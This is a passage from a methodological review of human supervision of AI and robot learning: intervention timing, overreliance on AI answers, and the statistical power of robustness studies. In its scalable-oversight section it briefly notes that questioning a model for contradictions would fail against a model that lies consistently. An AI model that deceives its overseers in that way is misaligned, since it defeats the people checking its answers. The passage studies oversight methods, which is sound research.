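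Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists in the chest study benefited either. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a more recent review, reports that less experienced readers generally gain the most. The findings are compatible because the review compares specialists with trainees and emergency doctors, while the chest study included only radiologists. Differences within a profession may be too small or irregular to infer from job history.

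### Twenty-seven people and a robot in a tunnel

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is the most detailed comparison of robot supervisors. Its participants were 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash University. The study is probably the source of the novice and expert models in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, which also used data from 27 people.

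Each participant watched a simulated robot on tracks explore four tunnel systems, following it on a 3D map and through its cameras. The aim was to cover as much ground as possible in a limited time. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same mission until they intervened. The mission stopped as soon as the participant intervened, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward to find out how much the robot would have explored.

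Each of the four missions had a planned failure. In three, the robot got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end or near an obstacle on a slope. In Scenario 3, it went back through a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a shorter new one. The researchers timed each intervention relative to the point when the robot had been stuck at the planned failure for ten seconds.

Participants took a quiz meant to assess their expertise, but the researchers grouped them afterwards by their self-reported experience with AI, robotics and similar missions.

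| | Novices | Intermediates | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Timing | Early, with little variation | Later, closer to the failure | Later, closer to the failure |
| Direction of the waypoint | Often poor | Often poor | Consistently away from the trouble |
| Area explored afterwards | No significant gain over the robot alone | More than the robot alone | More than the robot alone |
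| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people knew the robot often frees itself and gave it time to do so. One of them still thought they had acted too soon in one mission, because the robot seemed about to correct itself. Most people in every group placed the waypoint near the robot, so the groups differed mainly in which way the waypoint pointed. In the narrow-tunnel mission, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the tunnel that was about to trap it.

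In Scenario 3, the robot explored more on its own than with human help. It made its mistake near the end of the mission, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it. Most of the others had presumably interrupted the robot while it was doing well.

The limit of one intervention probably makes novices look worse than they are. Someone who steps in early can't help if the robot gets stuck later, whereas in a real mission they could intervene again. The evidence for differences between groups is also weaker than the published p-values indicate, because the analysis treats 108 interventions by 27 people as independent. Still, the pattern is plausible. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people take over when a robot stops making progress, and experience seems to change how long they are willing to wait.

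The confidence ratings are a reason not to rely on self-assessment. Novices were as confident as experienced people and much more confident than intermediates, although only 19 of the 27 gave ratings. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem among programmers, who rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had failed to fix a silent defect.

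### Why a noisy expert makes a poor novice

Many scripted novices are experts with random errors added. If real novices err in a consistent direction, these scripts get them wrong. Here are some invented timings, in seconds before (−) or after (+) the robot gets stuck:

| Supervisor | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 | Mission 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | +2 | +8 | −4 | +10 | +4 |
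| Expert with random noise | +42 | −32 | +36 | −30 | +4 |
| Novice | −38 | −30 | −35 | −33 | −34 |

The noisy script adds or subtracts 40 seconds at random. Its timings have the same average as the expert's but are far more spread out. The novice's timings are less spread out than the expert's, but all are early.

Suppose that in each mission the robot hesitates at a junction for 20 seconds, recovers without help, and gets stuck in a dead end 20 seconds later. The novice always takes over during the hesitation, while the noisy script does so half the time and otherwise takes over after the robot is stuck. A method such as RLIF, which treats the robot's last action before a takeover as a mistake, would learn from the novice that hesitating at junctions is bad. It would learn nothing about the dead end, however much data the novice provided, because the robot would never reach it. A larger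 dataset from the script would at least include the real failure. A researcher who tested RLIF only with the script could therefore conclude that it works well even when help is badly timed.

A better script would make the gate trigger sooner but keep its timing fairly regular. It would also use worse waypoints, with errors biased towards hazards, because the novices in the tunnel study tended to send the robot towards hazards they hadn't recognised.

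How novices err depends on the task. Novices in the tunnel study stepped in too early, while those in the coding study mostly failed to step in at all. A robot that stops moving looks as if it needs help, but faulty code that passes its checks looks finished. Researchers therefore can't simulate novices the same way for every task, and need at least some data from real novices at the task they are studying.

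### Experts who teach differently but no better

The Waterloo students taught a robot to recognise household objects such as a cup, a stapler and a honey jar. Each student taught it five objects in each of five sessions, using a tablet to name each object and save pictures of it. They then asked the robot to find objects on the table. The robot used a learning method that tends to forget objects from earlier sessions for half the students, and one designed to remember them for the other half.

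The self-described experts showed the robot an average of 6.1 pictures per object, compared with 3.9 for the others. The difference came from the people who worked with the forgetful robot. By the fifth session, the experts among them saved 11.5 pictures per object and the non-experts 3.1. Ayub and colleagues suggest that the experts were trying to make up for the robot's declining performance.

Their extra effort made no significant difference to accuracy. By the last session, the forgetful robot found 26% of the objects that students asked for, and the other robot found 55%. Extra pictures of new objects don't help a robot remember earlier ones. Reteaching the earlier objects would have addressed the forgetting more directly, but only six of the 40 students ever did. Knowing how to program robots apparently didn't help them work out what to teach this one.

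This is weak evidence that either learning method is robust to supervisor quality. Programming experience may be the wrong measure of a good teacher. The students also chose which objects to test, so a student who asked only for recent objects could make a robot that forgets earlier ones look better. The students also differed in how they named objects. They gave the red cup 14 different names, one student called the stapler "The Better Robot", and ten used one name for at least two different objects, such as "cup" for both a cup and a mug.

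### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

Supervisors of a capable AI are instead tempted to believe it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people answered hard two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its actual accuracy was 75%.

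In the first study, 192 workers from Prolific each answered four questions, gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time, since it had got one of each person's four questions wrong in advance. People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the AI got wrong, but by a rough calculation they rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers.

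In 40 of the 72 successes, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer. The rest included slips and lucky guesses. So people's own questioning led to the right answer on about one in five of the questions the AI had got wrong. Scores on a numeracy test were only weakly related to accuracy (a correlation of 0.25) and did not predict it once the researchers took other factors into account.

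Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, although they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

The second study used more committed people and gave them more time. The researchers selected 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, but it did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

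Professional experience in law or medicine did not predict better results. This is not very surprising, because the analysis averaged a doctor's performance over all 48 questions, only 12 of which were about surgery. Also, only 16 people in the sample reported medical experience and only 10 reported legal experience.

Ten more freelancers did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 88% and 90%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Their standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. On 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points.

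Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But seeing the AI's answer probably pulled both good and bad supervisors towards the AI's own score of 75%. A study that compared good and bad supervisors under those conditions would find little difference and might call the oversight method robust, even though the supervisors were contributing very little.

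Task knowledge may also explain some earlier successes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot did better than the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, people were less often right after longer conversations. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis can't confirm this explanation.

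### Testing only experts or only novices

Testing only experts is defensible when only experts will use the system. If a hospital allows only radiologists to work with an AI, results from medical students matter little. Experts in the same job can still differ enough to test robustness. Without AI help, the radiologists in the chest X-ray study detected from 20% to 93% of the abnormalities, though most of their detection rates were much closer together. Reporting only the experts' average discards this variation.

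A study that recruits only experts doesn't show what happens once people with less training use the system. The tunnel results suggest that these users would differ from experts in when they intervene as well as how well they do it, so a researcher can't estimate the effect of less training by subtracting a few points from the experts' results.

The case for testing only novices comes from research on scalable oversight. Future AI systems may know more than any expert, but researchers can't study that gap on questions whose answers they can check with confidence. Recchia and colleagues therefore chose topics that most participants knew little about. This reproduces the gap in knowledge, but a Prolific worker who spends seven minutes on a question about Lojban has little training, time or reason to care. A future supervisor of powerful AI would presumably have much more of all three.

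Novice-only studies also can't show whether a method would hold back a strong supervisor, as the AI's answers may have held back the best freelancers. Using novices doesn't make the AI itself any better at deceiving, either. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that lies consistently. A closer match for the human side of the problem might be someone with long practice at questioning AI systems but working outside their own subject, like the student debaters who served as judges for Michael and colleagues.

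## What a handful of supervisors can prove

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (December 2025) introduced SiLRI, a method for training a real robot arm with human help. The paper describes SiLRI as effective "across human operators with varying skill levels", but the evidence for this claim about operators in general comes from only two people.

### Two operators and one task

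SiLRI starts from the idea that a person's corrections are more reliable in some situations than in others. For example, people pick up a decorative knot in much the same way every time, but their movements vary a lot when they try to hang it on a small hook. SiLRI fits a model of the operator that gives, for each situation s, an average action β(s) and the spread of actions around it. The robot's policy π then minimises

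[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (λ(s) + 1)

Q is the robot's estimate of future reward, and the squared term measures how far the robot's action is from the operator's average action. The weight λ(s) grows where the robot's action differs from that average by more than the spread of the operator's actions allows, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. The robot therefore copies the operator where the operator is consistent, and relies more on Q elsewhere. It would also copy the operator's consistent mistakes.

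The researchers tested the effect of operator skill on Push-T, a task in which the arm pushes a T-shaped object. A skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to finish, and an unskilled one needed 125. These step counts measure supervisor quality independently of the trained robot. Each operator then supervised one hour-long training run with SiLRI and one with HG-DAgger. SiLRI's average success rate was about 74% over the last ten minutes. HG-DAgger's was 63% at the end, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. The researchers concluded that HG-DAgger is more sensitive to the quality of interventions.

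A study with one run per operator and method can't separate the operator's skill from luck. Robots explore partly at random, so the same person could train the same method twice and get different results. *CRAX* (2026) found large differences between runs even without people, when it trained eight algorithms 20 times each on simulated control tasks. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

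The paper on SiLRI doesn't give the final success rate of each run. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that HG-DAgger's two runs ended at 40% and 86%, which average 63%. A conventional 95% interval for that average is

63 ± 12.7 × 23

or about 292 points either way. The 23 is the standard error, the typical size of the error in an average. The multiplier is 12.7 instead of the usual 2 or so because two values give a very poor estimate of their own spread. Success rates can only lie between 0 and 100%, so this interval rules out nothing.

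SiLRI's steadier results could also be luck. If operator skill affected neither method and both had equal, normally distributed noise, one method's two runs would still be at least twice as far apart as the other's about 59% of the time. On two tasks in the *CRAX* experiments, the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

The two operators may also have differed less than their skills suggest, because the researchers had written a procedure for when to intervene. It told operators to:

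- complete the task themselves for the first three to five episodes;
- leave the robot alone after it first went badly off course;
- step in earlier if it went wrong twice in the same place;
- give a full demonstration after five failures in a row.

Operators couldn't follow this strictly, but it still gave a novice a rule for timing that most novices would not have. The procedure makes sense for comparing methods fairly, but it hides some of the variation that matters for testing robustness, especially since the researchers say that timing strongly affects HIL-SERL and ConRFT, two of SiLRI's other rivals. They left both out of the two-operator test.

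The conference version, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* at ICML 2026, covers nine tasks instead of eight. More tasks help show that SiLRI learns quickly, but they can't replace more operators. The researchers still did more than many others in their field by testing a second operator and showing an interval. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on models that control real robots from images and instructions, and found that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

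### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. For results about groups of people, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* says the unit is the person, however many times researchers observe each one. Counting repeated observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* illustrates it with ten rats that researchers test on three consecutive days, which produces 30 measurements but only ten units of analysis.

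The unit a study should count depends on its claim. After training, the SiLRI researchers tested each finished policy 15 times per task. On Push-T, their policy succeeded ten times and HG-DAgger's eight. Another hundred tests would measure those two policies more precisely, but would not show what would happen with a different operator. *Physical AI* says that "repetition should match the claim", and treats test runs, training runs and operators as separate sources of variation. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that support for a claim about handling unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of attempts.

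The CSIRO tunnel study, which found that novices intervene earlier than more experienced people, shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. Jiang and colleagues report the effect of expertise on timing as F(2,96) = 5.35, p = .006. F compares the variation between groups with the variation left over, and the 96 reflects how much independent information there is about that leftover variation. It equals the 108 interventions (27 people times four missions) minus the 12 combinations of mission and expertise group.

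But each person's level of expertise was the same in every mission. A test between people would have 27 − 3 = 24 residual degrees of freedom instead of 96, and it would also have to allow for similarities between one person's four interventions. If ρ is the correlation between a person's timings in different missions, after allowing for the mission and the group, F falls to roughly 5.35 / (1 + 3ρ).

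| Analysis | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Published, 96 degrees of freedom | 5.35 | .006 |
| Between people, ρ = 0 | 5.35 | .012 |
| Between people, ρ = 0.2 | 3.34 | .052 |
| Between people, ρ = 0.5 | 2.14 | .14 |

Jiang and colleagues don't report ρ, but someone who is patient in one mission is probably patient in the next, so a ρ of 0.2 or more is plausible. The result for waypoint placement is even weaker. Its F of 3.40 gives p = .037 in the published analysis but p = .05 in a between-people analysis, even if ρ is zero.

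This recount weakens the evidence, but it doesn't show that novices and experts supervise alike. The same paper correctly uses the person as the unit of analysis for its confidence ratings, where it reports F(2,16) for 19 people in three groups.

Another weakness is that the comparison with the unassisted robot may include only one unassisted run per mission, since its degrees of freedom imply 112 observations, four more than the participants provided. If so, the finding that novices did no better than the robot alone depends on how the robot happened to do in those four runs.

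### More supervisors or more runs

Suppose that J supervisors each train a robot R times with method A and R times with method B. The advantage of A over B may differ from one supervisor to the next, perhaps because A suits people with quick reactions. Call the variance of this true advantage v, and call the variance between repeated runs by the same supervisor with the same method e. The variance of the measured average advantage is then

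v / J + 2e / (JR)

The 2 is there because both methods have noisy runs. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra supervisors shrink both.

The next table sets both v and e to 100, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for each. Every row uses 40 training runs in total. The last column gives the approximate distance from the average to either end of a 95% interval.

| Supervisors | Runs per method, each | Standard error | 95% interval, ± |
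|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7.7 | 98 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.9 | 19 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.9 | 8 |

A study with two supervisors and unlimited runs would still have a standard error of 7.1. Its interval would also be much wider than that standard error suggests, because two people provide almost no information about how much supervisors vary.

For a task like Push-T, where a run takes an hour, every row needs 40 hours of robot time. Twenty people would each spend two hours at the controls, while two people would each spend 20 hours and would no longer be novices by the end. Recruiting and instructing 20 people takes extra work, but a laboratory that plans to repeat each run several times could often learn more by giving those runs to new people.

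*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu et al., 2026) derives a similar result for robots that open doors and drawers in randomly arranged IKEA shelves. Repeated attempts at the same arrangements reduce the error only up to a point, and reducing it further requires more arrangements. When comparing two robots, the paper recommends testing both on some of the same arrangements, so that the difficulty of those arrangements cancels out.

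Having every supervisor use both methods works in the same way, because a generally poor supervisor lowers both scores. However, Gläßer and colleagues assume that a shared arrangement is equally hard for both robots. The equivalent assumption about supervisors is that everyone gets the same advantage from method A, which sets v to zero. Ten runs by each of two people would then be as good as one run by each of 20. But this assumption rules out ranking reversals, where some supervisors do better with method B, and these are one of the main things a robustness study needs to look for. If A is better by 5 points on average and v is 100, about three supervisors in ten would do better with B, assuming a normal distribution.

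Relative robustness is harder to measure than an average advantage, because it is a difference between two differences. With one good supervisor, one poor one and R runs each per method, the variance of the gap between the two methods' falls is

2v + 4e / R

Here v covers only differences between people of similar quality. The SiLRI experiment uses this design with R = 1. If both variances were 100, the standard error would be 24.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 14.1. With ten good and ten poor supervisors, each doing one run per method, the standard error would be 7.7 points. That is twice the standard error of the average advantage across the same 20 people.

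All these figures depend on v and e. If supervisors hardly differ in which method suits them, repeated runs by a few people are nearly as useful as runs by many. But a study with two supervisors can't establish that supervisors differ so little.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Robustness claims often take the form "it worked for everyone". Suppose a share p of all supervisors would fail with a method. The chance that n randomly chosen supervisors all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

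p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for early medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

| Supervisors, all successful | Upper 95% limit on the share who would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Drug-safety researchers often use an approximation called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives as 3/n. It works well for 59 supervisors, but for two it gives an impossible limit of 150%.

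Teegavarapu and colleagues report that their findings about when and how people intervene held for all eight participants. Even so, up to 31% of similar operators could behave differently. All eight had experience controlling a robot remotely, so this 31% limit doesn't cover people who have never done it.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisors are a random sample, but most laboratories recruit whoever is nearby and willing. Researchers need to decide what counts as failure before they see the results. If they set the minimum success rate at 60% after the worst supervisor reaches 62%, the fact that every supervisor passed means very little. One good run per person is also weak evidence that the person would succeed again.

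If one of eight supervisors fails, the upper limit rises from 31% to 47%. This strongly tempts researchers to explain the failure away, perhaps by saying that the person hadn't understood the instructions.

Small samples can rule out very common problems. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. That result is enough to justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the treatment is harmless.

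### When a test finds no difference

Another common argument for robustness is that experts and novices got results that "did not differ significantly". Suppose four experts and four novices each supervise one training run, and success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 14 points. If having a novice supervisor lowers the success rate by 15 points on average, about three quarters of such studies would still find no significant difference with a standard t-test.

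The interval is more informative than the test. If the measured fall were 5 points, the 95% interval would run from a fall of about 30 points to a gain of about 20. That result would be consistent with a method that is robust, one that is fragile, or even one that works better with novices. To support a claim of absolute robustness, researchers need an interval that excludes any fall larger than the stated margin, which they can check with an equivalence test.

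Small studies also mislead when they find an effect. With these numbers, a measured fall must be at least 24 points to be significant, so every study that detected the true fall of 15 would exaggerate it. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns of both problems and concludes that underpowered studies are unlikely to add much insight.

Comparing two methods by their p-values is another mistake. Suppose method A's performance falls by 25 points with novices, which is significant, and method B's falls by 15, which is not. B may still be no more robust than A. If each fall has a standard error of 10 points and different people supervised each method, the difference between the falls is 10 points with a standard error of 14, which could easily be chance. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* recommends testing such differences directly.

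### What a small study can establish

*Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends psychology experiments with very few participants. It argues that studying a few people intensively, with each person as a separate replication, produces robust results that other researchers can readily repeat, and that adding participants does nothing to fix weak measurement, weak theory or poor experimental control. This is a good argument for examining individual supervisors closely, especially to detect ranking reversals, which an average can hide.

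*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can happen, using a simulation of 50 people with 500 trials each. The average effect in the population was zero, but individuals had real effects in both directions. A test of the average correctly found no effect, while separate tests of each person found a significant effect in 32 of the 50. If the effect were the advantage of method A over method B, the average would suggest that the choice of method doesn't matter, although it would matter to most supervisors.

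Ince and colleagues use the individual results to estimate what share of the population would show an effect in the same experiment. If that share is γ, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability that a randomly chosen person tests positive is

0.05 · (1 − γ) + γ

Suppose eight supervisors each do significantly better with A than with B in their own repeated runs. The same kind of calculation as before gives a lower 95% limit of 67% for γ, so A's advantage is probably not confined to a minority of such people. With only two supervisors, both with significant results, the limit is 18%. But if nobody had an effect, both tests would come out positive only once in 400 tries, so even two people can show convincingly that somebody has an effect.

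The drawback is that each supervisor needs enough runs for a separate test. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, five runs per method would detect only differences of about 15 points or more. On Push-T, those runs would take each operator ten hours. Separate tests are much more practical for labelling clips or judging debates, where one person can make dozens of decisions in an afternoon. However, a method that learns from the labels would still need to be trained separately for each person.

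A small study can also disprove a general claim. If a company says its robot learns from any trained operator, one trained operator who fails repeatedly disproves the claim, but no number of successful operators could prove it with the same certainty. A laboratory with time for only a few supervisors could therefore look for the people most likely to make the method fail and give each enough runs to show that a failure wasn't bad luck.

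## Study designs that would test robustness to supervisor quality

To support a claim of robustness, rather than disprove one, a study must be planned around differences between supervisors. Suppose a laboratory has two methods, A and B, for training a robot arm with human takeovers, and the researchers suspect that A is more robust to unskilled operators. Each training run takes an hour.

### Building the study

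The researchers first have to say which supervisors A should be robust to, in terms specific enough to recruit from, such as "warehouse staff after a half-day course" rather than "users". They also have to decide whether to claim absolute robustness (with a margin of perhaps 10 points), relative robustness or a stable ranking.

Before anyone works with either method, the researchers measure how good each person is at supervising. They could show each person recordings of robots at work and time how quickly that person notices one that is stuck. They could then have the person complete a different task by remote control and count the steps. This gives separate scores for timing and correction. Testing some people twice would show how much of the variation in the scores is luck. If half of it is, an analysis that predicts success from the scores will find only half the true effect of quality,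 which makes every method look more robust than it is.

The researchers then choose operators from across the range of scores instead of taking the first volunteers. If they take half from each end of the range, they need only a third as many people to measure a steady trend as they would with an even spread. But they should also include some people from the middle, because only those people can show whether success falls steadily as skill declines or drops sharply below some level.

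Every operator then supervises both methods in a crossed design. At each level of supervisor quality, half the operators start with method A and half with method B. The experimenters reset the robot to the same untrained policy before each run, because a novice who inherited a robot partly trained by an expert would look better than they are.

A suitable model of the results is

score = a + b·q + u + w + ε

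Each method has its own average, a, and its own sensitivity, b, to the supervisor's quality, q. u is how well the supervisor does with any method, beyond what the test measured, w is how well the supervisor suits this particular method, and ε is luck in the run. The analysis treats u and w as random effects, meaning that the supervisors in the study are a sample from a population, so its intervals allow for supervisors who didn't take part. With only one run per supervisor and method, the analysis can't separate w from ε, so a few supervisors should repeat a run.

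Random-effects models can be hard to fit with small samples. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations in which a very simple model of yes-or-no outcomes needed at least 50 groups with 50 observations each. A small laboratory can instead subtract each operator's B score from their A score and analyse the differences, one per operator.

Studies should report results for the operators with whom the method worked worst, as well as the average. The lowest score is partly bad luck, though. If 20 operators were equally good and their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest score would still be about 19 points below the average. Researchers could invite the lowest-scoring few back for another run and report both results. They could also report the share of operators who fell below a minimum success rate set in advance.

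### Finding weak supervisors or creating them

People who do badly on the quality test are realistic weak supervisors, but they may also be less interested in the task or less used to computers. If A fails with them, the researchers can't be sure that poor timing or poor corrections caused the failure. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which competent people to handicap.

Time pressure is the easiest handicap to apply, for example by having one person watch three robots, but it simulates an overworked expert better than a novice. An expert in a hurry still knows which grasp will hold, and will use it if they notice the problem in time. Giving supervisors less information, such as one camera view instead of two, simulates missing facts but not mistaken beliefs.

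Giving people less training is the most realistic way to produce novices. Researchers could recruit beginners and give a randomly chosen half the full course and the rest only the safety instructions. However, someone who has taken the course can't later serve as an untrained operator, and the untrained half will also learn on the job.

Researchers should repeat the quality test under whichever handicap they use and compare the errors with those of real novices. Rushed experts who take over too late and novices who take over too early could score similarly overall but cause trouble for different methods. For most robustness claims, the best evidence would come from real novices, some of them randomly assigned to training to show how much of the problem comes from lack of skill.

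### Showing that a fall is small

To support a claim of absolute robustness, researchers can use a non-inferiority test to check whether any drop in results with novices is smaller than the stated margin. An equivalence test checks whether the difference in either direction is smaller than the margin. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) splits an equivalence test into a non-inferiority test and a non-superiority test. A robustness claim usually needs only non-inferiority, since few people would object if a method worked better with novices.

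Researchers can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. For equivalence, the whole interval has to lie inside the margins, while for non-inferiority, only the end that represents the larger fall has to. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of two AI models on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the models were equivalent by that standard. The interval also excluded zero, which suggests a real but small difference.

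The number of people a non-inferiority test needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 · SD² · (1.645 + 0.842)² / (margin − true fall)²

The 1.645 comes from a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the method robust, and the 0.842 from an 80% chance of success if the method is as robust as planned. With a margin of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 within each group, the true fall makes an enormous difference:

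| True fall with poor supervisors | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28 |
| 2.5 points | 50 |
| 5 points | 112 |
| 7.5 points | 446 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that the required sample size grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. A two-sided equivalence test would need 39 people per group even with no true difference, because the result has to fall within both the upper and lower margins. That calculation uses 1.282 instead of 0.842. The paper keeps 0.842 for its two-sided tests, which would give them about 60% power instead of 80%.

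With four people per group, the same formula gives about 26 points as the smallest margin a study can test. The real figure is nearer 30, because four people give a poor estimate of how much a group varies. A method could lose a quarter of its success rate and still pass. Researchers should base the margin on what users can tolerate, such as how many dropped parts a factory can accept, rather than on what their sample size allows.

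A method can also pass because the "poor" supervisors were nearly as good as the others. Researchers can help rule this out by checking the supervisors' scores on the quality test and by including another method already known to do worse with poor supervisors. If that method's results don't fall either, the poor supervisors probably weren't bad enough.

### Showing that one method is more robust

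To claim that A is more robust than B, researchers have to compare how far each method falls. This is a test of the interaction between method and supervisor quality. In a crossed design it reduces to a simple comparison, because

(A's fall) − (B's fall) = (A's lead with good supervisors) − (A's lead with poor supervisors)

If A trails B by 2 points with good supervisors and leads by 10 with poor ones, A's score falls 12 points less than B's when supervisors are poor. The researchers calculate A's lead separately for each supervisor and test whether the average lead differs between the good and poor groups.

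Testing whether one method's performance falls further than the other's when supervisors are worse takes far more people than testing which method is better on average. Suppose, as earlier, that the standard deviation is 10 points both for repeated runs and for people's true differences in which method suits them. With one run per person and method, detecting an average lead of 10 points takes about 19 people, at 80% power and a one-sided 5% level. Detecting a 10-point difference between the falls takes 76. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 300, sixteen times as many as detecting the 10-point average lead.

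The choice of scale can also affect which method looks more robust to supervisor quality. Suppose method A's success rate falls from 98% to 90% and method B's falls from 60% to 52%. Both lose 8 points, but A's failure rate is now five times as high, while B's is only 1.2 times as high. Researchers need to say beforehand whether they will compare the drop in points or the ratio of failure rates. A ranking reversal shows up on either scale, because the method with the higher success rate also has the lower failure rate.

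### A study planned around an interaction

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond better to an AI adviser that sometimes declines to give advice. Participants made eight personal finance decisions. The adviser always gave a recommendation to a random half of them, and declined to advise the others on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the adviser's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

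The preparation is a good model for supervisor studies. The researchers tested versions of the instructions on 360 people until readers understood them. They ran a pilot with 113 people and used the results in a power analysis, which estimates how many participants a study needs. They preregistered the main study, recording their plans, including the rules for excluding people, before they collected the data. They balanced the two conditions across levels of self-rated expertise, and the analysis accounted for possible correlation between each person's two final decisions.

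Of 600 people recruited, 455 remained after the exclusions. Among the 30% who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance was 73.4% without abstention and 68.1% with it. The interaction was significant (p = .016), which shows that the effect of abstention depends on the user. But the drop among the less confident group could easily have been chance, so the study doesn't establish that abstention makes less confident people reject advice.

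The interaction depended on the measure of supervisor quality. It disappeared when Wolczynski and colleagues replaced self-rated expertise with the accuracy of people's own first answers. Researchers who try several measures and report only the one that shows an interaction may be reporting a chance result. Naming the main measure in the preregistration prevents this.

A robustness study should change two parts of this procedure. It should keep people who fail the check of whether they understood the instructions, instead of excluding them. It should also choose its sample size differently, because the power analysis here relied on a pilot in which perhaps 35 people would have counted as experts. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) warns that a large effect in a small pilot can be misleading and leave the main experiment too small. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference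 that would matter in practice, and to use the pilot to estimate variation and find confusing instructions.

### Practice, fatigue and safety

In a crossed design, people have practised by the time they use their second method. If operators gain 6 points from practice, those who start with A make B look 6 points better than it is, and those who start with B make A look 6 points better. Starting half the operators on each method cancels this out on average. It does not help if people learn more about supervising from A than from B, or if novices have nearly caught up with the experts by the second run. The programmers in the coding study became much better at fixing silent defects after a single round.

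As a check, the researchers can compare the first runs alone. They could also have each person supervise only one method, but then they could not compare the same person's results across methods. Campos and Adorno (2024), in *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, had every participant work under both conditions so that they needed fewer people. In the example with 76 operators, separate groups would require 224, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points in each group.

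Researchers can limit fatigue by holding the two runs on different days, and check for it by repeating the quality test at the end of each run. Wang and colleagues' *Argus* software simulates experiments with adjustable amounts of fatigue and practice, so researchers can see how these would affect a design's statistical power before recruiting anyone.

Labelling recorded clips is much easier to study. One set of answers can train both methods, so there is no need to balance the order in which people use them. Ten minutes each was enough for most of Kim and colleagues' datasets. At that rate, 76 people would need about 13 hours in total, compared with 152 hours for the robot study. So the first convincing tests of relative robustness will probably come from labelling, but their results won't carry over to takeovers, where timing matters.

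Robot studies with unskilled operators need limits on speed and force, and a researcher with an emergency stop. The researchers have to record every stop as part of the result, because whoever stops the robot is acting as a second, better supervisor. X-ray studies can use old cases so that a bad decision can't affect a patient's treatment.

### A programme for a small budget

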